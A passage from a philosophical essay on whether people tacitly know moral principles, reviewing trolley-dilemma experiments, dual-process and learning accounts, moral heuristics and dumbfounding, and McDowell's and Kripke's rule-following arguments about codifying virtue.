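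Such a change would count against a moral faculty that works in isolation from the rest of the mind, but not against tacit knowledge. Davies's version of the criterion requires that a state can change, and that the judgments depending on it change together. If argument can affect the state behind double-effect judgments, that state is more like an ordinary belief than a rule of syntax is.

The comparison with language may also be worth pursuing even if it turns out to be loose. Ron Mallon criticised it in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy inside and out*, but agreed that it could still guide research and raise distinctive questions that so far had few answers.

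### Later studies

The pattern in adults' verdicts also appears in other places. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* reports all three principles of harm among men and women of different ages in Russian and Western samples, although culture, sex and age explained some of the variation. Results from the mothers in Mexico, nine in ten of whose families were in the lower income band, give some support for two of the three principles.

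The evidence on families is less consistent. In 2019 Niklas Dworazik and colleagues reported that 56 mothers and their young children agreed on 71% of their answers to the ball stories, compared with about 58% expected by chance. They also found significant correlations between mothers and children on individual stories. Jean-Tron and colleagues used the same stories but found no significant agreement on any one of them. This is slight evidence against the view that children learn a list of verdicts at home, since children who learned each verdict from their mothers should agree with them. It is only slight because children who were guessing would also show no agreement beyond chance.

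The mothers' answers to another story fit Mikhail's model poorly. In that story, the only way to save a child from serious injury is to push her out of the ball's path, which will hurt her slightly. The model permits the push because she would presumably consent, so it is not battery. But more mothers declined to push than agreed to. They may have thought pushing was permissible but not wanted to do it, since the question was whether to push, not whether pushing was allowed.

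### How far the data show a common cause

The criterion requires a single state that helps to cause all the verdicts falling under a principle. The web studies make it unlikely that people rely on a list of stored verdicts about particular cases. Few people have a stored verdict on dropping a man through a footbridge, and Hauser and colleagues used artificial cases partly so that nobody would be familiar with them. Something must carry over from earlier experience or from birth, but it need not be the same thing for all six intention pairs. A person might have one sensitivity to human bodies used as obstacles, another to people left in fires, and so on. Cushman and colleagues use "principle" for any single factor that consistently shifts people's verdicts, and they make no assumption about the mechanism behind it.

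The gaps vary in size, which gives some reason for doubt. If a single weight for "harm as a means" simply added to the wrongness of each act, as Ines's weights do, the gap would be about the same in every intention pair. It was 1.12 points in a case about burning and between 0.24 and 0.50 in the other five. This is stronger evidence against simple addition than against a common cause. One state could have a bigger effect in some settings than in others, just as being in someone's care might double a wrong instead of adding 3 to it. People may also recognize a harm as a means more easily in some stories than in others.

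These gaps are also averages over many people. In five of the six intention pairs, the standard deviation of the gap was more than three times its average, so some people must have shown a large gap and others none or the reverse. If the gaps have a common cause, the same people should show a large gap in pair after pair. Cushman and colleagues could have checked this, since they had every person's ratings for all 18 pairs, but they report only the averages for each pair. Correlated gaps would be the easiest new evidence to obtain for the criterion. They would still not be proof, since someone who had read about double effect in a newspaper might deliberately apply it to every pair.

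Even a common cause would not show that people have Mikhail's rules rather than others. Suppose the train would hit a parked van whose owner is nowhere near it. In one story the van slows the train, and in another it only stands in front of a boulder that does. If a person has a general state for double effect, she should think it worse to use the van than to wreck it as a side effect. If she has a narrower rule about using people's bodies, the two stories should seem alike to her. The narrower rule gives the same verdicts as Mikhail's on Ned and Oscar, so this is Quine's problem of the two grammars again, but here the van stories could help tell the rules apart.

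Stronger evidence would come from observing the pattern appear, disappear or change. Researchers could follow children for several years. If a single state produces the intention gap, the gap should emerge in many kinds of story at about the same time. If it emerged in stories about pushing at five and in stories about fire at nine, separate states would be more likely. Brain injury could also provide evidence for a single state if it removed the intention gap in all kinds of case but left the action and contact gaps intact.

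Revision would be the easiest to study, and the 2006 experiment came close to studying it. People denied that the difference mattered in 17% of their explanations of verdicts on intention pairs, but by then they had finished all their ratings. An experimenter could give such people new intention pairs a week later, about chemicals or sharks instead of boxcars. If one state underlies their verdicts and their change of mind has altered it, the gap between their ratings should shrink in all the new pairs. If it shrinks only in pairs that resemble the one they discussed, their verdicts probably have several causes. If it doesn't shrink at all, the experiment won't show how many states there are, but it will be evidence that these people's beliefs don't affect whatever produces the gap.

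## Heuristics and dual processes: rival explanations of the same verdicts

Even if further experiments traced people's different verdicts on harm as a means and harm as a side effect to a single psychological state, that state might be nothing like Mikhail's rules about battery and double effect. It could be an alarm response to violence or a habit learned in childhood. Psychologists have proposed mechanisms of both kinds to explain the same verdicts. If they are right, people may tacitly know a principle that they would be embarrassed to state.

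### A quick alarm and a slower count

The psychologist Joshua Greene uses two competing processes to explain why most people permit Denise's act but not Frank's. In a slow, controlled process, people compare the numbers of deaths, which favours sacrificing one person in both cases. Frank's push off the footbridge also triggers a fast, negative emotional response, while Denise's switching the train to another track triggers hardly any. The processes therefore conflict only in the footbridge case, which would explain why it feels harder. Researchers call a verdict "utilitarian" if it favours saving the larger number and "deontological" if it rejects the harmful act, whatever moral philosophy the person making the judgment holds.

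Cushman (2013) reviews the evidence for some such division. People reach utilitarian verdicts more slowly when they have to do another task at the same time, but only in cases like the footbridge. Utilitarian verdicts are also associated with activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in controlled attention. Raising people's serotonin with a drug makes deontological verdicts more common, again only in cases like the footbridge.

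But Cushman thinks "emotion against reasoning" is a poor description of the two processes. Knowing that five is more than one only moves people who care about the five. The alarm also depends on information about the act, since it responds differently to a push and a switch. If it responds to one feature wherever that feature occurs, it could be a causal common factor, and investigators can try to identify the feature.

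### Force and intention

In *Pushing Moral Buttons*, Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009) tested a feature they call personal force. An agent uses personal force when his own muscles generate the force that acts directly on the victim, as when he pushes someone with his hands or a pole. Dropping a man through a trapdoor doesn't count, because gravity supplies the force.

People recruited in public places in New York and Boston each rated one of four versions of the footbridge case, with 72 to 160 people per version. They rated pushing the man with a pole about as harshly as pushing him by hand, so touching him seemed to make no difference. Distance also seemed to make no difference, since they rated using a trapdoor switch beside him much like using one far away. But they rated using the pole as less acceptable than using the switch beside him, with an effect size *d* of 0.40.

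The pattern held in another experiment, in which 91 people judged a man who saves five swimmers by getting a passenger off an overloaded speedboat. They used the scale from the web study of three principles, where 1 means forbidden. The average rating was 2.28 for pushing the passenger out by hand, 2.33 for pushing him with an oar, and 3.3 for accelerating so that he tumbled off the back. Greene and colleagues concluded that the web study's contact principle was really about personal force.

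They also regrouped that study's ratings of 19 harmful actions. The table shows the averages, with the gaps added.

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |

If people added one weight for force to another for intention, as Ines does, the gap would be the same in both rows. Instead, force makes harm worse only when the harm is a means. People may have a state that responds to the combination, or one state may amplify another. However, nineteen cases are few, and they differ in many ways besides force and intention.

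Another experiment poses more of a problem for Mikhail. It included the cases of Ned, who needs the train to hit a man, and Oscar, who needs it to hit a weight behind the man. This time people rated the two about equally, although the sample had a 97% chance of detecting even a small difference. Greene and colleagues attributed the original gap to the wording of Ned's story. When a man blocked the way to a switch on a narrow footbridge, however, people rated pushing him aside as worse than knocking him off while running for the switch.

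This result suggests that intention has no effect without personal force, but the regrouped ratings suggest that it does, since the gap of 0.67 in the table was statistically significant. It is also unclear whether the man on the narrow footbridge is harmed as a means, because the agent needs to move him but doesn't need him to fall. *Moral judgment reloaded*, which used a separate set of dilemmas, found that people's choices depended on force, intention, whether the agent's own life was at stake, and whether the victim would have died anyway.

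Some of these patterns are very widespread. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the same qualitative pattern in every country, based on 70,000 responses to three dilemmas. Bence Bago and colleagues repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries. According to the review *Beyond Trolleyology*, people in all 45 were more willing to accept the sacrifice in the switch case than in the footbridge case.

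*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, a 2025 study, reports that people in different countries rank the dilemmas in the same order, but that people in Eastern countries find the sacrifice less acceptable than people in Western ones. It notes that Awad and colleagues gave no evidence for attributing the shared order to basic cognitive processes rather than cultural norms. That criticism seems fair, because the same order would appear everywhere whether it came from an innate rule or from adults everywhere scolding children for pushing.

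### Values attached to actions

That scolding is important in Cushman's own account, for which he borrows two methods of learning from computer science. A model-based learner uses a map of causes and effects to work out where each option leads, then chooses the one with the best result. A model-free learner stores only a value for each action in each kind of situation, with no record of why the action was good. If the stored value is 1.3 and the action brings a reward of 2.0, the learner moves the value part of the way towards 2.0, say to 1.5.

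Experiments with rats show the difference between valuing an action and valuing its outcome. Experimenters train a hungry rat to press a lever for food, then feed it until it loses interest in eating and put it back by the lever. Under some conditions the rat starts pressing again, because pressing still has value for it even though the food no longer does.

On this account, pushing people has usually led to distress and punishment, so it carries a negative value even when it would save five lives, whereas throwing a switch has no such history. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett proposed a similar account, in which past outcomes can give the action "push person" a negative value even when pushing would now do good. People can also learn these values from films and warnings, without having pushed or shot anyone.

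Cushman extends the idea to intention by treating the choice of a subgoal as an action. Someone who uses a man to stop a train has to adopt the subgoal of harming him, which is a kind of subgoal that has generally led to bad outcomes, while someone who diverts the train only has to adopt the subgoal of diverting it. The distinction between action and omission also follows, because this kind of learning attaches values mainly to the available actions and not to doing nothing.

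There is some direct evidence that people react to actions apart from their outcomes. In one study, participants pretended to commit violent acts, such as firing a fake gun at the experimenter or hitting a plastic baby doll against a table. Their blood vessels constricted more than when they watched someone else do the same things, although nobody expected harm. Another study asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a stage knife. Their answers predicted their deontological verdicts, even two years later, whereas their distress at seeing a footballer break his leg was at best a weak predictor. These people resemble Nadia, who judges what others do by her own feelings.

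Ayars (2016) describes the footbridge case as a conflict between the value of saving five people and the disvalue of pushing a man. But such disvalue can't be enough for a moral verdict. A child who has burned herself on a stove may hate going near it without thinking it wrong to touch it. Something else, possibly a rule, has to turn the aversion into a judgment about right and wrong.

### A feature that stands in for another

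A moral heuristic is a quick rule for judging a case by an easily noticed feature that stands in for the morally relevant one. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adapted the idea from research on judgments of fact. For example, someone who doesn't know how common plane crashes are may judge by how easily she can remember one. This usually works, but it misleads her in the week after a crash.

Some people object that letting companies trade permits to pollute allows them to buy the right to do wrong. Sunstein suspected that this objection comes from a heuristic. Nobody should be able to buy permission to commit assault, because the right amount of assault is none. But some pollution is a by-product of things worth having. In his view, people who object to the permits are taking a rule that makes sense for crimes and applying it to a case where the reason for the rule is missing.

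Sunstein also discussed an experiment by Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff, who asked people to choose between two equally priced cars. In a serious crash, drivers of Car A had a 2% chance of dying. Drivers of Car B had a 1% chance, plus a 0.01% chance that the airbag would kill them. More than two-thirds chose Car A. Sunstein thought they were applying a rule against rewarding betrayal, which makes sense for babysitters but not for airbags. Koehler and Gershoff replied that the choice might be reasonable, since a death caused by a safety device also damages people's trust in manufacturers and regulators.

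Sunstein (2005), in *On Moral Intuitions and Moral Heuristics*, maintained that we can identify such errors without endorsing any contentious moral view. The airbag example favours him about as much as any could, because the people choosing were risking their own lives, yet even there the experimenters disagreed with him. Calling a state a heuristic involves a claim about what matters morally as well as about causes. Personal force might be a heuristic if it stands in for something like malice or a readiness to be violent, but someone who thinks that hands-on killing really is worse would call the same state moral insight.

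### Certainty without reasons

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt became known for cases in which people seem to have a verdict but no reasons for it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the original experiment with students at the University of Virginia. One of its three stories was about a man who can save his wife only by stealing, and Haidt expected students to reason about it calmly. The others were about incest and cannibalism. He also invited the students to drink juice into which he had dipped a sterilised cockroach, and to sign away their souls after death.

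In the incest story, the siblings Julie and Mark have sex once on holiday. They use two forms of contraception, enjoy it, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most people say the siblings did wrong. *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* recounts how the experimenter answered each reason participants gave, for instance by pointing to the contraception when they mentioned deformed children, until they ran out of reasons. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding and took it as evidence that reasons had not produced the verdict.

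The psychologist Edward Royzman and his colleagues objected that many people don't believe the story when it says that nothing bad will come of it. Someone who still expects Julie and Mark to regret that night has a reason for her verdict, and the experimenter's assurance may only have made her stop arguing. The objection is convincing up to a point, because an experimenter can't make people believe that the act is harmless by writing the story that way. *Stranger than Fiction* reports that some people, when pressed, say that incest will probably harm the pair psychologically or ruin their relationship. But they may have thought of this only after being asked, so their answer doesn't prove that an expectation of harm produced their verdict.

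*Moral Judgment as Categorization (MJAC)* offers another explanation, that people learn taboo acts are wrong without hearing anyone discuss why. *Just wrong?* (McHugh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a Scottish parliamentary committee that, in 2016, took less than a minute to reject a petition to legalise incest between consenting adults, and didn't debate it. A child who learned about incest this way might have memorised a single verdict.

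Dumbfounding alone can't distinguish such an entry from a tacit principle, since Ines could be unable to give a reason in either case. Asking her about half-siblings, adopted siblings and first cousins would help. If her verdicts grew milder as the relationship became more distant, even for pairs she had never thought about, she would probably have something more than one memorised ruling.

### Rules from a few examples

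The philosopher Shaun Nichols argues that people can acquire real moral rules by statistical inference from a few examples. On his account, when all the examples fit a narrow rule, they support that rule over a broader one that would also cover them.

Suppose a child wonders whether a rule forbids only causing harm or also letting it happen. Suppose also that the narrow rule covers four kinds of behaviour, and the broad rule covers those four and four more. If adults choose examples at random from what the rule forbids, any given kind of harmful act has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. Any particular sequence of three such examples then has a probability of 1/64 under the narrow rule and 1/512 under the broad one. Seeing three examples of causing harm therefore favours the narrow rule by eight to one, so a child who began with no preference should now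 be about 89% confident in it.

Nobody has told her that omissions are different. Nichols's account therefore weakens Mikhail's argument that children hear too little to learn such distinctions. But the account depends heavily on how adults choose their examples. If adults scold children for pushing only because pushing is what they happen to see, their silence about omissions is much weaker evidence that omissions are different.

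Statistical learning of this kind can still produce a structured theory. Once the child has learned the narrow rule, she can apply it to a way of causing harm that she has never seen punished. That is harder for someone who has only learned a separate value for each familiar act.

People also reach verdicts in situations where they have had no examples. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, propose that in new circumstances people adopt rules that would lead to better consequences if everyone followed them. They report this pattern in adults and children. *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a 2025 review, describes one of their stories, about a new hook for fishing in a lake. If only a few people use the hook, there is no problem, but if too many do, the fish population collapses.

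Suppose the lake can support three people using the hook. If Ann is the only person who wants one, universalization permits her to use it. If thirty other people want one too, universalization forbids her to use it, even if none of them ever buys a hook and Ann's own catch does no damage. A judge who considered only the consequences of Ann's action would permit it in both cases.

By the Evans and Davies criterion, someone who universalizes may have no state corresponding to a rule about hooks. She could tacitly know a more general principle, roughly that an act is wrong when disaster would follow if everyone who wanted to do it did so. The state underlying that knowledge could then help cause her verdicts on littering and not voting, once she has worked out what would happen if everyone did the same.

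### Which principle, and is it moral?

Cushman, Young and Greene (2010) thought, in *Our multi-system moral psychology*, that theories that had once looked contradictory were beginning to be reconciled, because each described part of a larger set of interacting systems. The criterion for tacit knowledge is another reason to doubt that all these accounts are rivals, since under it the state behind a person's judgments could be a rule, an alarm or a stored value.

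Suppose a single state makes Ines judge deliberate harm more harshly whenever someone inflicts it by muscular force, and so helps to cause her verdicts on the footbridge, pole and speedboat cases. She then tacitly knows, in the Evans and Davies sense, that harming someone as a means is worse when one does it with one's own muscles. Mikhail would be right that she has a principle, though he would have misidentified it.

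Greene and colleagues doubt that philosophers who defend double effect would want to combine it with muscular force, which they call a "normatively ugly bride". But the combined principle doesn't have to be attractive to count as a moral principle, because it still links a feature of acts to a moral status. It may explain Ines's verdicts even if muscular force makes no real difference to how wrong an act is.

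Omissions are different, because the state that produces the verdict may have no moral content. Cushman and Greene (2011), in *The Philosopher in the Theater*, suggest that people condemn harmful actions more than harmful omissions partly because they see actions as more fully the causes of what follows. For example, people see a man who rolls a ball at some bowling pins as more responsible for the pins' falling than a woman who lets the ball roll past her. If so, Ines may have a principle against causing harm and a separate, non-moral tendency to see actions as causes, in which case she wouldn't need a moral principle about omissions.

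Two findings support this. Judgments about how much punishment someone deserves depend more on causation than judgments of wrongness do, and the gap between actions and omissions is also larger for punishment. A brain-imaging study found more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when people judged omissions. This activity was highest in the people who condemned omissions most, as if it took extra thought to treat omissions as harshly as actions. If people were applying a rule that excuses omissions, it should have been highest in those with the largest gap between actions and omissions. So the people in the earlier web study who cited the action principle may well have worked it out after making their judgments.

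Greene and Young (2020) note that none of the neural systems known to shape moral thinking appears to be specifically moral. This is a problem for the idea of a separate moral faculty, but not for tacit knowledge, because a state that also helps Ines understand bowling can still contribute to all her verdicts on harm.

Cushman's account conflicts with the others if people store separate values for pushing, stabbing and shooting. He points out that a model-free learner can't use a change in one value to adjust the rest immediately, because it has no record of how they are connected. Each value might still affect many verdicts on one kind of violence, but no general principle about harm would underlie all the verdicts. If people instead store a value for the subgoal of harming a person, that single state could affect verdicts on every kind of violence.

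### What loss can show

In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues studied six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region needed for normal social emotions. These patients gave unusually many utilitarian verdicts in dilemmas where a highly aversive act would serve the general welfare. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of studies of such patients, reports that their moral decisions are typically normal unless the case involves personally causing someone serious bodily harm.

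One would expect this pattern if the damage had removed Greene's alarm and left the slower count intact. But the damage also impairs the patients' judgment of harmful intent. *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) examined how such patients judge people who try to do harm and fail. The review describes these patients as relying mainly on outcomes when they judge attempted or accidental harm. A state that responded only to muscular force would not affect verdicts about a failed poisoning.

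The damage may therefore have removed either a single state with broad effects or several states that depend on the same region. An injury to a region that supports emotion might disable many separate aversions at once, just as blocking one flow of nutrients could disable ten of the hundred compartments.

Patients with damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory and for imagining scenes, differ from healthy people in the opposite direction. In *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016) found that the patients approved utilitarian options significantly less often than the comparison group, and that their skin responses indicated stronger emotional arousal. These opposite effects are good evidence that more than one process contributes to the verdicts, but they don't show how many principles any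 of the processes contains.

### What revision could show

Experiments on revision could be more precise because an experimenter can choose what to change. The table lists what each account seems to predict.

| Account | If the person loses the state | If something changes her view |
|---|---|---|
| Mikhail's rule of double effect | She no longer distinguishes means from side effects, with or without personal force. | Her verdicts change together, including those on unfamiliar kinds of harm. |
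| Greene's alarm | She approves more often of harm by personal force, but her verdicts on switches stay the same. | Argument changes her considered verdicts more than her quick ones. |
| Separate action values | She becomes more lenient about one familiar kind of act. | New experience of that act changes her verdict on it, but not on other acts. |
| Sunstein's heuristics | She stops reacting to the stand-in feature. | She withdraws a verdict when she sees that the feature and what it stands for have come apart. |
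| Universalization | She judges Ann only by the effects of Ann's own fishing. | She changes her verdict as soon as she learns how many others want the hook. |

An experimenter who persuades people to adopt or reject a principle has to look for changes in their later verdicts on new cases, not just record what they say about the principle. Even an expert's stated principle can depend on which verdict she gave first. Cushman and Greene describe a study of about 280 people with graduate degrees in philosophy. Those who judged a switch case before a push case were about 30% more likely to later endorse the doctrine of double effect than those who judged the cases in the opposite order. The effect was just as strong among specialists in ethics with doctorates.

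To test whether actions have their own stored values, researchers could have volunteers spend two months learning sumo wrestling, which rewards them for pushing people over. If pushing has its own stored value, the volunteers should become more lenient about pushing a man off a footbridge but not about dropping him through a trapdoor. Under Mikhail's rules, neither verdict should change. A negative result would be hard to interpret, though, because model-free values belong to an action in a particular situation, so a value learned in a wrestling ring might not transfer to a footbridge.

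Cushman proposed a simpler test that needs no training. It compares pushing someone to his death with one's hands, which is a typical way to do harm, with pushing him with one's buttocks, which is an unusual one. If experience of typical harms shapes people's verdicts, they should judge the push with the hands more harshly, even when the contact and the force are the same. Double effect and personal force give no reason to expect a difference. If people did judge the unusual push less harshly, the principle behind their verdicts would be about the ways people usually hurt one another.

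## The rule-following argument that virtue cannot be codified

A rule, an alarm or a stored value would each explain Ines's consistency by something general inside her. The best-known argument that consistency needs no general principle is in the philosopher John McDowell's *Virtue and Reason* (1979). McDowell thought that nobody could codify a good person's knowledge of how to act, that is, write it out as principles from which the right verdict follows in every case. He thought such a person still judges consistently, because in his view even counting in twos doesn't depend on a formula for its consistency.

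### McDowell's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. A virtue is a reliable sensitivity. A kind person can tell when a situation calls for kindness, and this is her reason for acting, whereas a lioness defending her cubs acts from instinct. Because the kind person reliably gets it right, her sensitivity is a form of knowledge.
2. It is tempting to explain her consistency by a rule working within her. On this view she knows a universal principle, though she may not be able to express it straight away, and she deduces each verdict from the principle and the facts of the case.
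3. No adult's moral outlook seems to fit into such a principle. However subtle the code, cases will turn up in which applying it mechanically strikes its own author as wrong, even though she hasn't changed her mind.
4. People resist this because they assume that only a formula could make her latest verdict consistent with her earlier ones. But Wittgenstein's example of a pupil learning to add two shows that no rule inside a person secures this, even where there is a formula.
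5. So a person can go on judging in the same way without a codifiable principle.

Wittgenstein's pupil learns the instruction "add 2" and correctly writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000. Then he writes 1004 and 1008, and nobody can persuade him that he has made a mistake. Everything he did before that point is compatible with this mistake. He may even have said "I'm adding 2 each time", but he had covered only a finite part of an endless series. If we had explained his first 500 answers by a mental mechanism that guarantees the whole series, we would have credited him with something those answers couldn't establish.

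Suppose Ines has a pupil like this, a newcomer to the panel who has learned her nine verdicts on lying and on acting for a small gain. Ines expects her to add the weights and score injuring someone to save a life at −2. The newcomer scores it at 10 and insists that she is going on exactly as before. The nine verdicts don't rule this out, and if Ines tells her to add the weights, the newcomer may take "add" in some unexpected way too.

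McDowell thought we are right to be confident that pupils won't behave like this, but he wanted to change our idea of what that confidence rests on. He quoted Stanley Cavell, who traced our agreement in using words to shared interests and feelings, and to a shared sense of what is similar to what, what is outrageous and what counts as forgiveness. Cavell called all this a "whirl of organism". Many people find it too flimsy a basis for arithmetic, let alone morality, so they imagine rules that guide us like rails, an idea McDowell called a "consoling myth".

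The example of the pupil can't show that morality is uncodifiable, however, because "add 2" is itself a formula. It only removes a reason for thinking that there must be a moral formula. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, an argument from rule-following seems to apply wherever people use concepts or reason. If the argument threatened Kant's supreme moral principle no more than it threatens a basic law of logic, Kantians would have little reason to worry about it.

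McDowell supports uncodifiability directly by appealing to the experience of writing a code and then finding a case it gets wrong. Linguists have the same experience with grammars. They find sentences that a grammar allows but fluent speakers reject, and conclude that the grammar needs more work. McDowell's case would be stronger if exceptions to moral codes kept turning up at the same rate however much people refined the codes.

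He also discusses hard cases, in which arguments run out and someone can only ask, "But don't you see?" McDowell denies that she must either know a formula she can't yet articulate or have nothing to see and just be deciding what to say. Even a proof convinces only people who share a sense of what counts as doing the same thing again, so relying on such a sense in a hard case doesn't make her judgment a mere decision. This shows that her judgment can be genuine without a tacit formula, though she might still have one.

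### Formulas, outsiders and mechanisms

It is easy to run together three claims in this area:

- **Uncodifiability:** no finite formula captures a good person's verdicts.
- **Shapelessness:** only those who share, or at least understand, a moral outlook can see what the acts falling under a moral term have in common.
- **No mechanism:** nothing inside a person explains her moral competence.

Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, traces the shapelessness thesis to McDowell as well, although the label comes from Simon Blackburn. The thesis usually concerns thick concepts, such as cruelty and courage, which seem to describe an act and evaluate it at once. Suppose a stranger who has no idea why anyone minds humiliation watches the panel sort 200 complaints. The panel counts reading out a man's debts at a meeting, laughing at his accent, and clapping for too long after his speech as humiliating.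 If the thesis is true, the stranger won't be able to sort the next complaint, because he can't see what these acts have in common.

McDowell used this argument against non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments express attitudes and don't state facts. Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations* that non-cognitivists think a thick concept can be split into a description and an evaluation, so that someone could master the description alone. If no neutral description picks out the right acts, there is no such description to master. Roberts argues in *Shapelessness and the Thick* (2011) that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be split in this way is committed to shapelessness, and so to a radical holism and to particularism.

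But the stranger's failure would support only a weak form of shapelessness, on which no neutral pattern is part of what "humiliating" means. Someone who already knew which acts were humiliating might still discover a neutral pattern among them. Ruling that out requires the stronger claim that no such pattern exists, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is doubtful that anyone could establish this just by reflecting on concepts. Väyrynen adds that the stranger's kind of difficulty may not be specific to evaluation. A creature that never sat down, for example, might have similar trouble with the word "chair".

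In *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, Tsu (2012) argues that uncodifiability entails shapelessness. If all right acts shared some natural property, such as maximising happiness, a principle could link that property to rightness, and morality would be codifiable. But shapelessness does not entail uncodifiability if principles may contain moral words. The panel could state and use the principle "Cruelty always counts against an act", even if the stranger could not understand it. McDowell expected any such formula to contain words that produce further hard cases.

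The claim that there is no mechanism doesn't follow from either of the others. People recognise a friend's face without a formula, but nobody concludes that their brains play no part. McDowell didn't make so strong a claim either. He granted that a good scientific argument about someone's physiology could give us grounds for expecting 1002 after 1000. He called a psychological mechanism idle if we postulate it from the pupil's answers, because those answers support it no better than they support our expectation of the next answer.

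He also imagined a pupil who writes 1002 and 1004 but feels that sheer habit has taken over from his reason. A physiological theory might predict every number this pupil writes but leave out the fact that the numbers no longer make sense to him as a way of continuing the series.

Shapelessness is compatible with the causal criterion for tacit knowledge. A single state might produce all of Ines's verdicts on humiliation, and the stranger could identify it if losing it made all those verdicts milder. He could even sort new complaints by watching whether the state became active, while still seeing nothing that the acts had in common.

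### Kripke's sceptical problem

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. She works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", a rule that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. All her past answers fit both rules, so the sceptic asks what fact about her makes 125 the answer that accords with what she meant.

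Unlike Quine's two grammars, plus and quus give different answers in some cases, so her answer to 68 + 57 rules out one of them. But it is still compatible with countless other strange rules that differ from addition only for larger numbers.

Kripke had three objections to the obvious reply that she was disposed to answer 125 all along. Her dispositions are finite, since some numbers are so long that she would die before reading them. She is also disposed to make mistakes, such as forgetting to carry, and those aren't part of what she means by "plus". Finally, a disposition determines what she will answer, while what she means is supposed to determine what she ought to answer. McDowell (1984), in *Wittgenstein on Following a Rule*, describes how natural this last thought is. We think of understanding a word as something like a contract that obliges us to use it in certain ways from then on.

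The same problem arises for Ines. Suppose the panel has reached file 6,212. All her verdicts so far fit both the principle that lying counts against an act and the principle that lying counts against an act up to file 10,000 and in its favour afterwards. If a causal common factor, a single state, makes lies count against acts in all her verdicts, and that state never receives information about file numbers, then it will treat file 10,001 like the others. An investigator who knew this could reject the odd principle before the panel reached that file. McDowell allowed this kind of physiological argument.

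It helps less with mistakes. Suppose Ines's state responds to lies only half as strongly after nine at night, so that a lie told for a small gain scores 3 instead of 5. Her principle might give lying a weight of 4, with tiredness interfering at night, or it might give lying a weight of 4 by day and 2 by night. The causes are the same on both descriptions, and nothing in the state itself makes the evening verdicts errors. Kripke made a similar point about machines. A calculator with a worn part is malfunctioning only by the standard of what its designer intended, and Ines has no designer to set such a standard.

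If she rereads the file in the morning and withdraws the 3, that is a reason to call the 3 a mistake. But correcting herself is another disposition, and it can also go wrong, for example when a persuasive colleague talks her out of a verdict that followed from her own principle.

A better reason is that a single explanation can cover several failings. If Ines also misspells names and adds up badly after nine, tiredness explains all three failings, and we don't need a special principle about lies told in files she reads at night. This reasoning works less well for her lenient verdict on the bluff at cards. Finding a separate state behind that verdict would show how the exception arises, but not whether it is part of her principle or a blind spot.

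So a common cause solves much of the problem about finite evidence but not the problem about mistakes, because somebody still has to decide which of the state's effects to count as interference. Relying on such a decision is acceptable if the aim is to explain Ines's verdicts, since linguists do the same when they separate a speaker's grammar from her slips of the tongue. But it isn't good enough for someone who hopes the state will determine what Ines ought to say.

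(Evans's language isn't immune either. A theorist could test a speaker on every sentence, but if she misunderstood one, he would still have to decide whether that was a slip.)

### Learning from finitely many cases

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue that moral competence requires a pattern. They begin with an example in which we hear that someone broke a promise and judge that she acted wrongly. We change our minds when we learn that she had to break it to save a life, and change them back when we learn that many more people died as a result. Each time, a new non-moral fact changes our verdict.

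We learn the word "wrong" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith thought the best explanation of this ability is that the examples have something in common, which we learn to recognize. They argued that if wrong acts had no non-moral pattern, our success with new cases would be inexplicable.

Particularists often reply that "wrong" is like "game". Wittgenstein pointed out that board games, ball games and the rest have no feature in common and are linked only by overlapping similarities. Tsu sets out Jackson, Pettit and Smith's answer. If the first and second of four games share one feature, the second and third share another, and the third and fourth share yet another, then all four fit a disjunctive pattern, that of having the first feature, the second or the third. This pattern is less trivial than that of being one of those four games,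 because a fifth game could also fit it.

Jay Garfield objected that a pattern has to be short and clear for people with limited minds to learn it. But if it were short and clear, somebody would probably have written it down by now, and nobody has produced a convincing one even for games. Jackson, Pettit and Smith could answer that people can latch on to a pattern without being able to articulate it, which is what tacit knowledge would allow. Tsu replies that they then need to explain how people do it. That demand is reasonable, and the mirror constraint meets only half of it. The constraint describes what someone would be like if she had latched on to a pattern she couldn't state, but it doesn't explain how she would have latched on to it.

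Jonathan Dancy's reply drew on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory of prototypes, on which people classify things by how closely they resemble typical examples. A robin, for instance, is a clearer case of a bird than a penguin is. A learner could then recognise new wrong acts by their resemblance to typical ones, without finding a feature they all share. This is a good answer to anyone who insists on a common feature, but it is less effective against the claim that there is a pattern, because acts that resemble each other must do so in some respect. If the learner compares acts by their non-moral features, closeness to the typical examples is itself a non-moral pattern, although a complicated one.

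McDowell's defenders can say that a virtuous person compares acts by features that only a moral outlook reveals. A child learns what cruelty is from a few examples and some explanation of why each was cruel, and then applies the concept to new cases. McDowell agreed that this is remarkable, but he thought it would be even more remarkable if the child were following a hidden formula, because the child would have to guess the formula from those few examples. He preferred to say that, given our common human nature, this kind of teaching can change which similarities a person notices.

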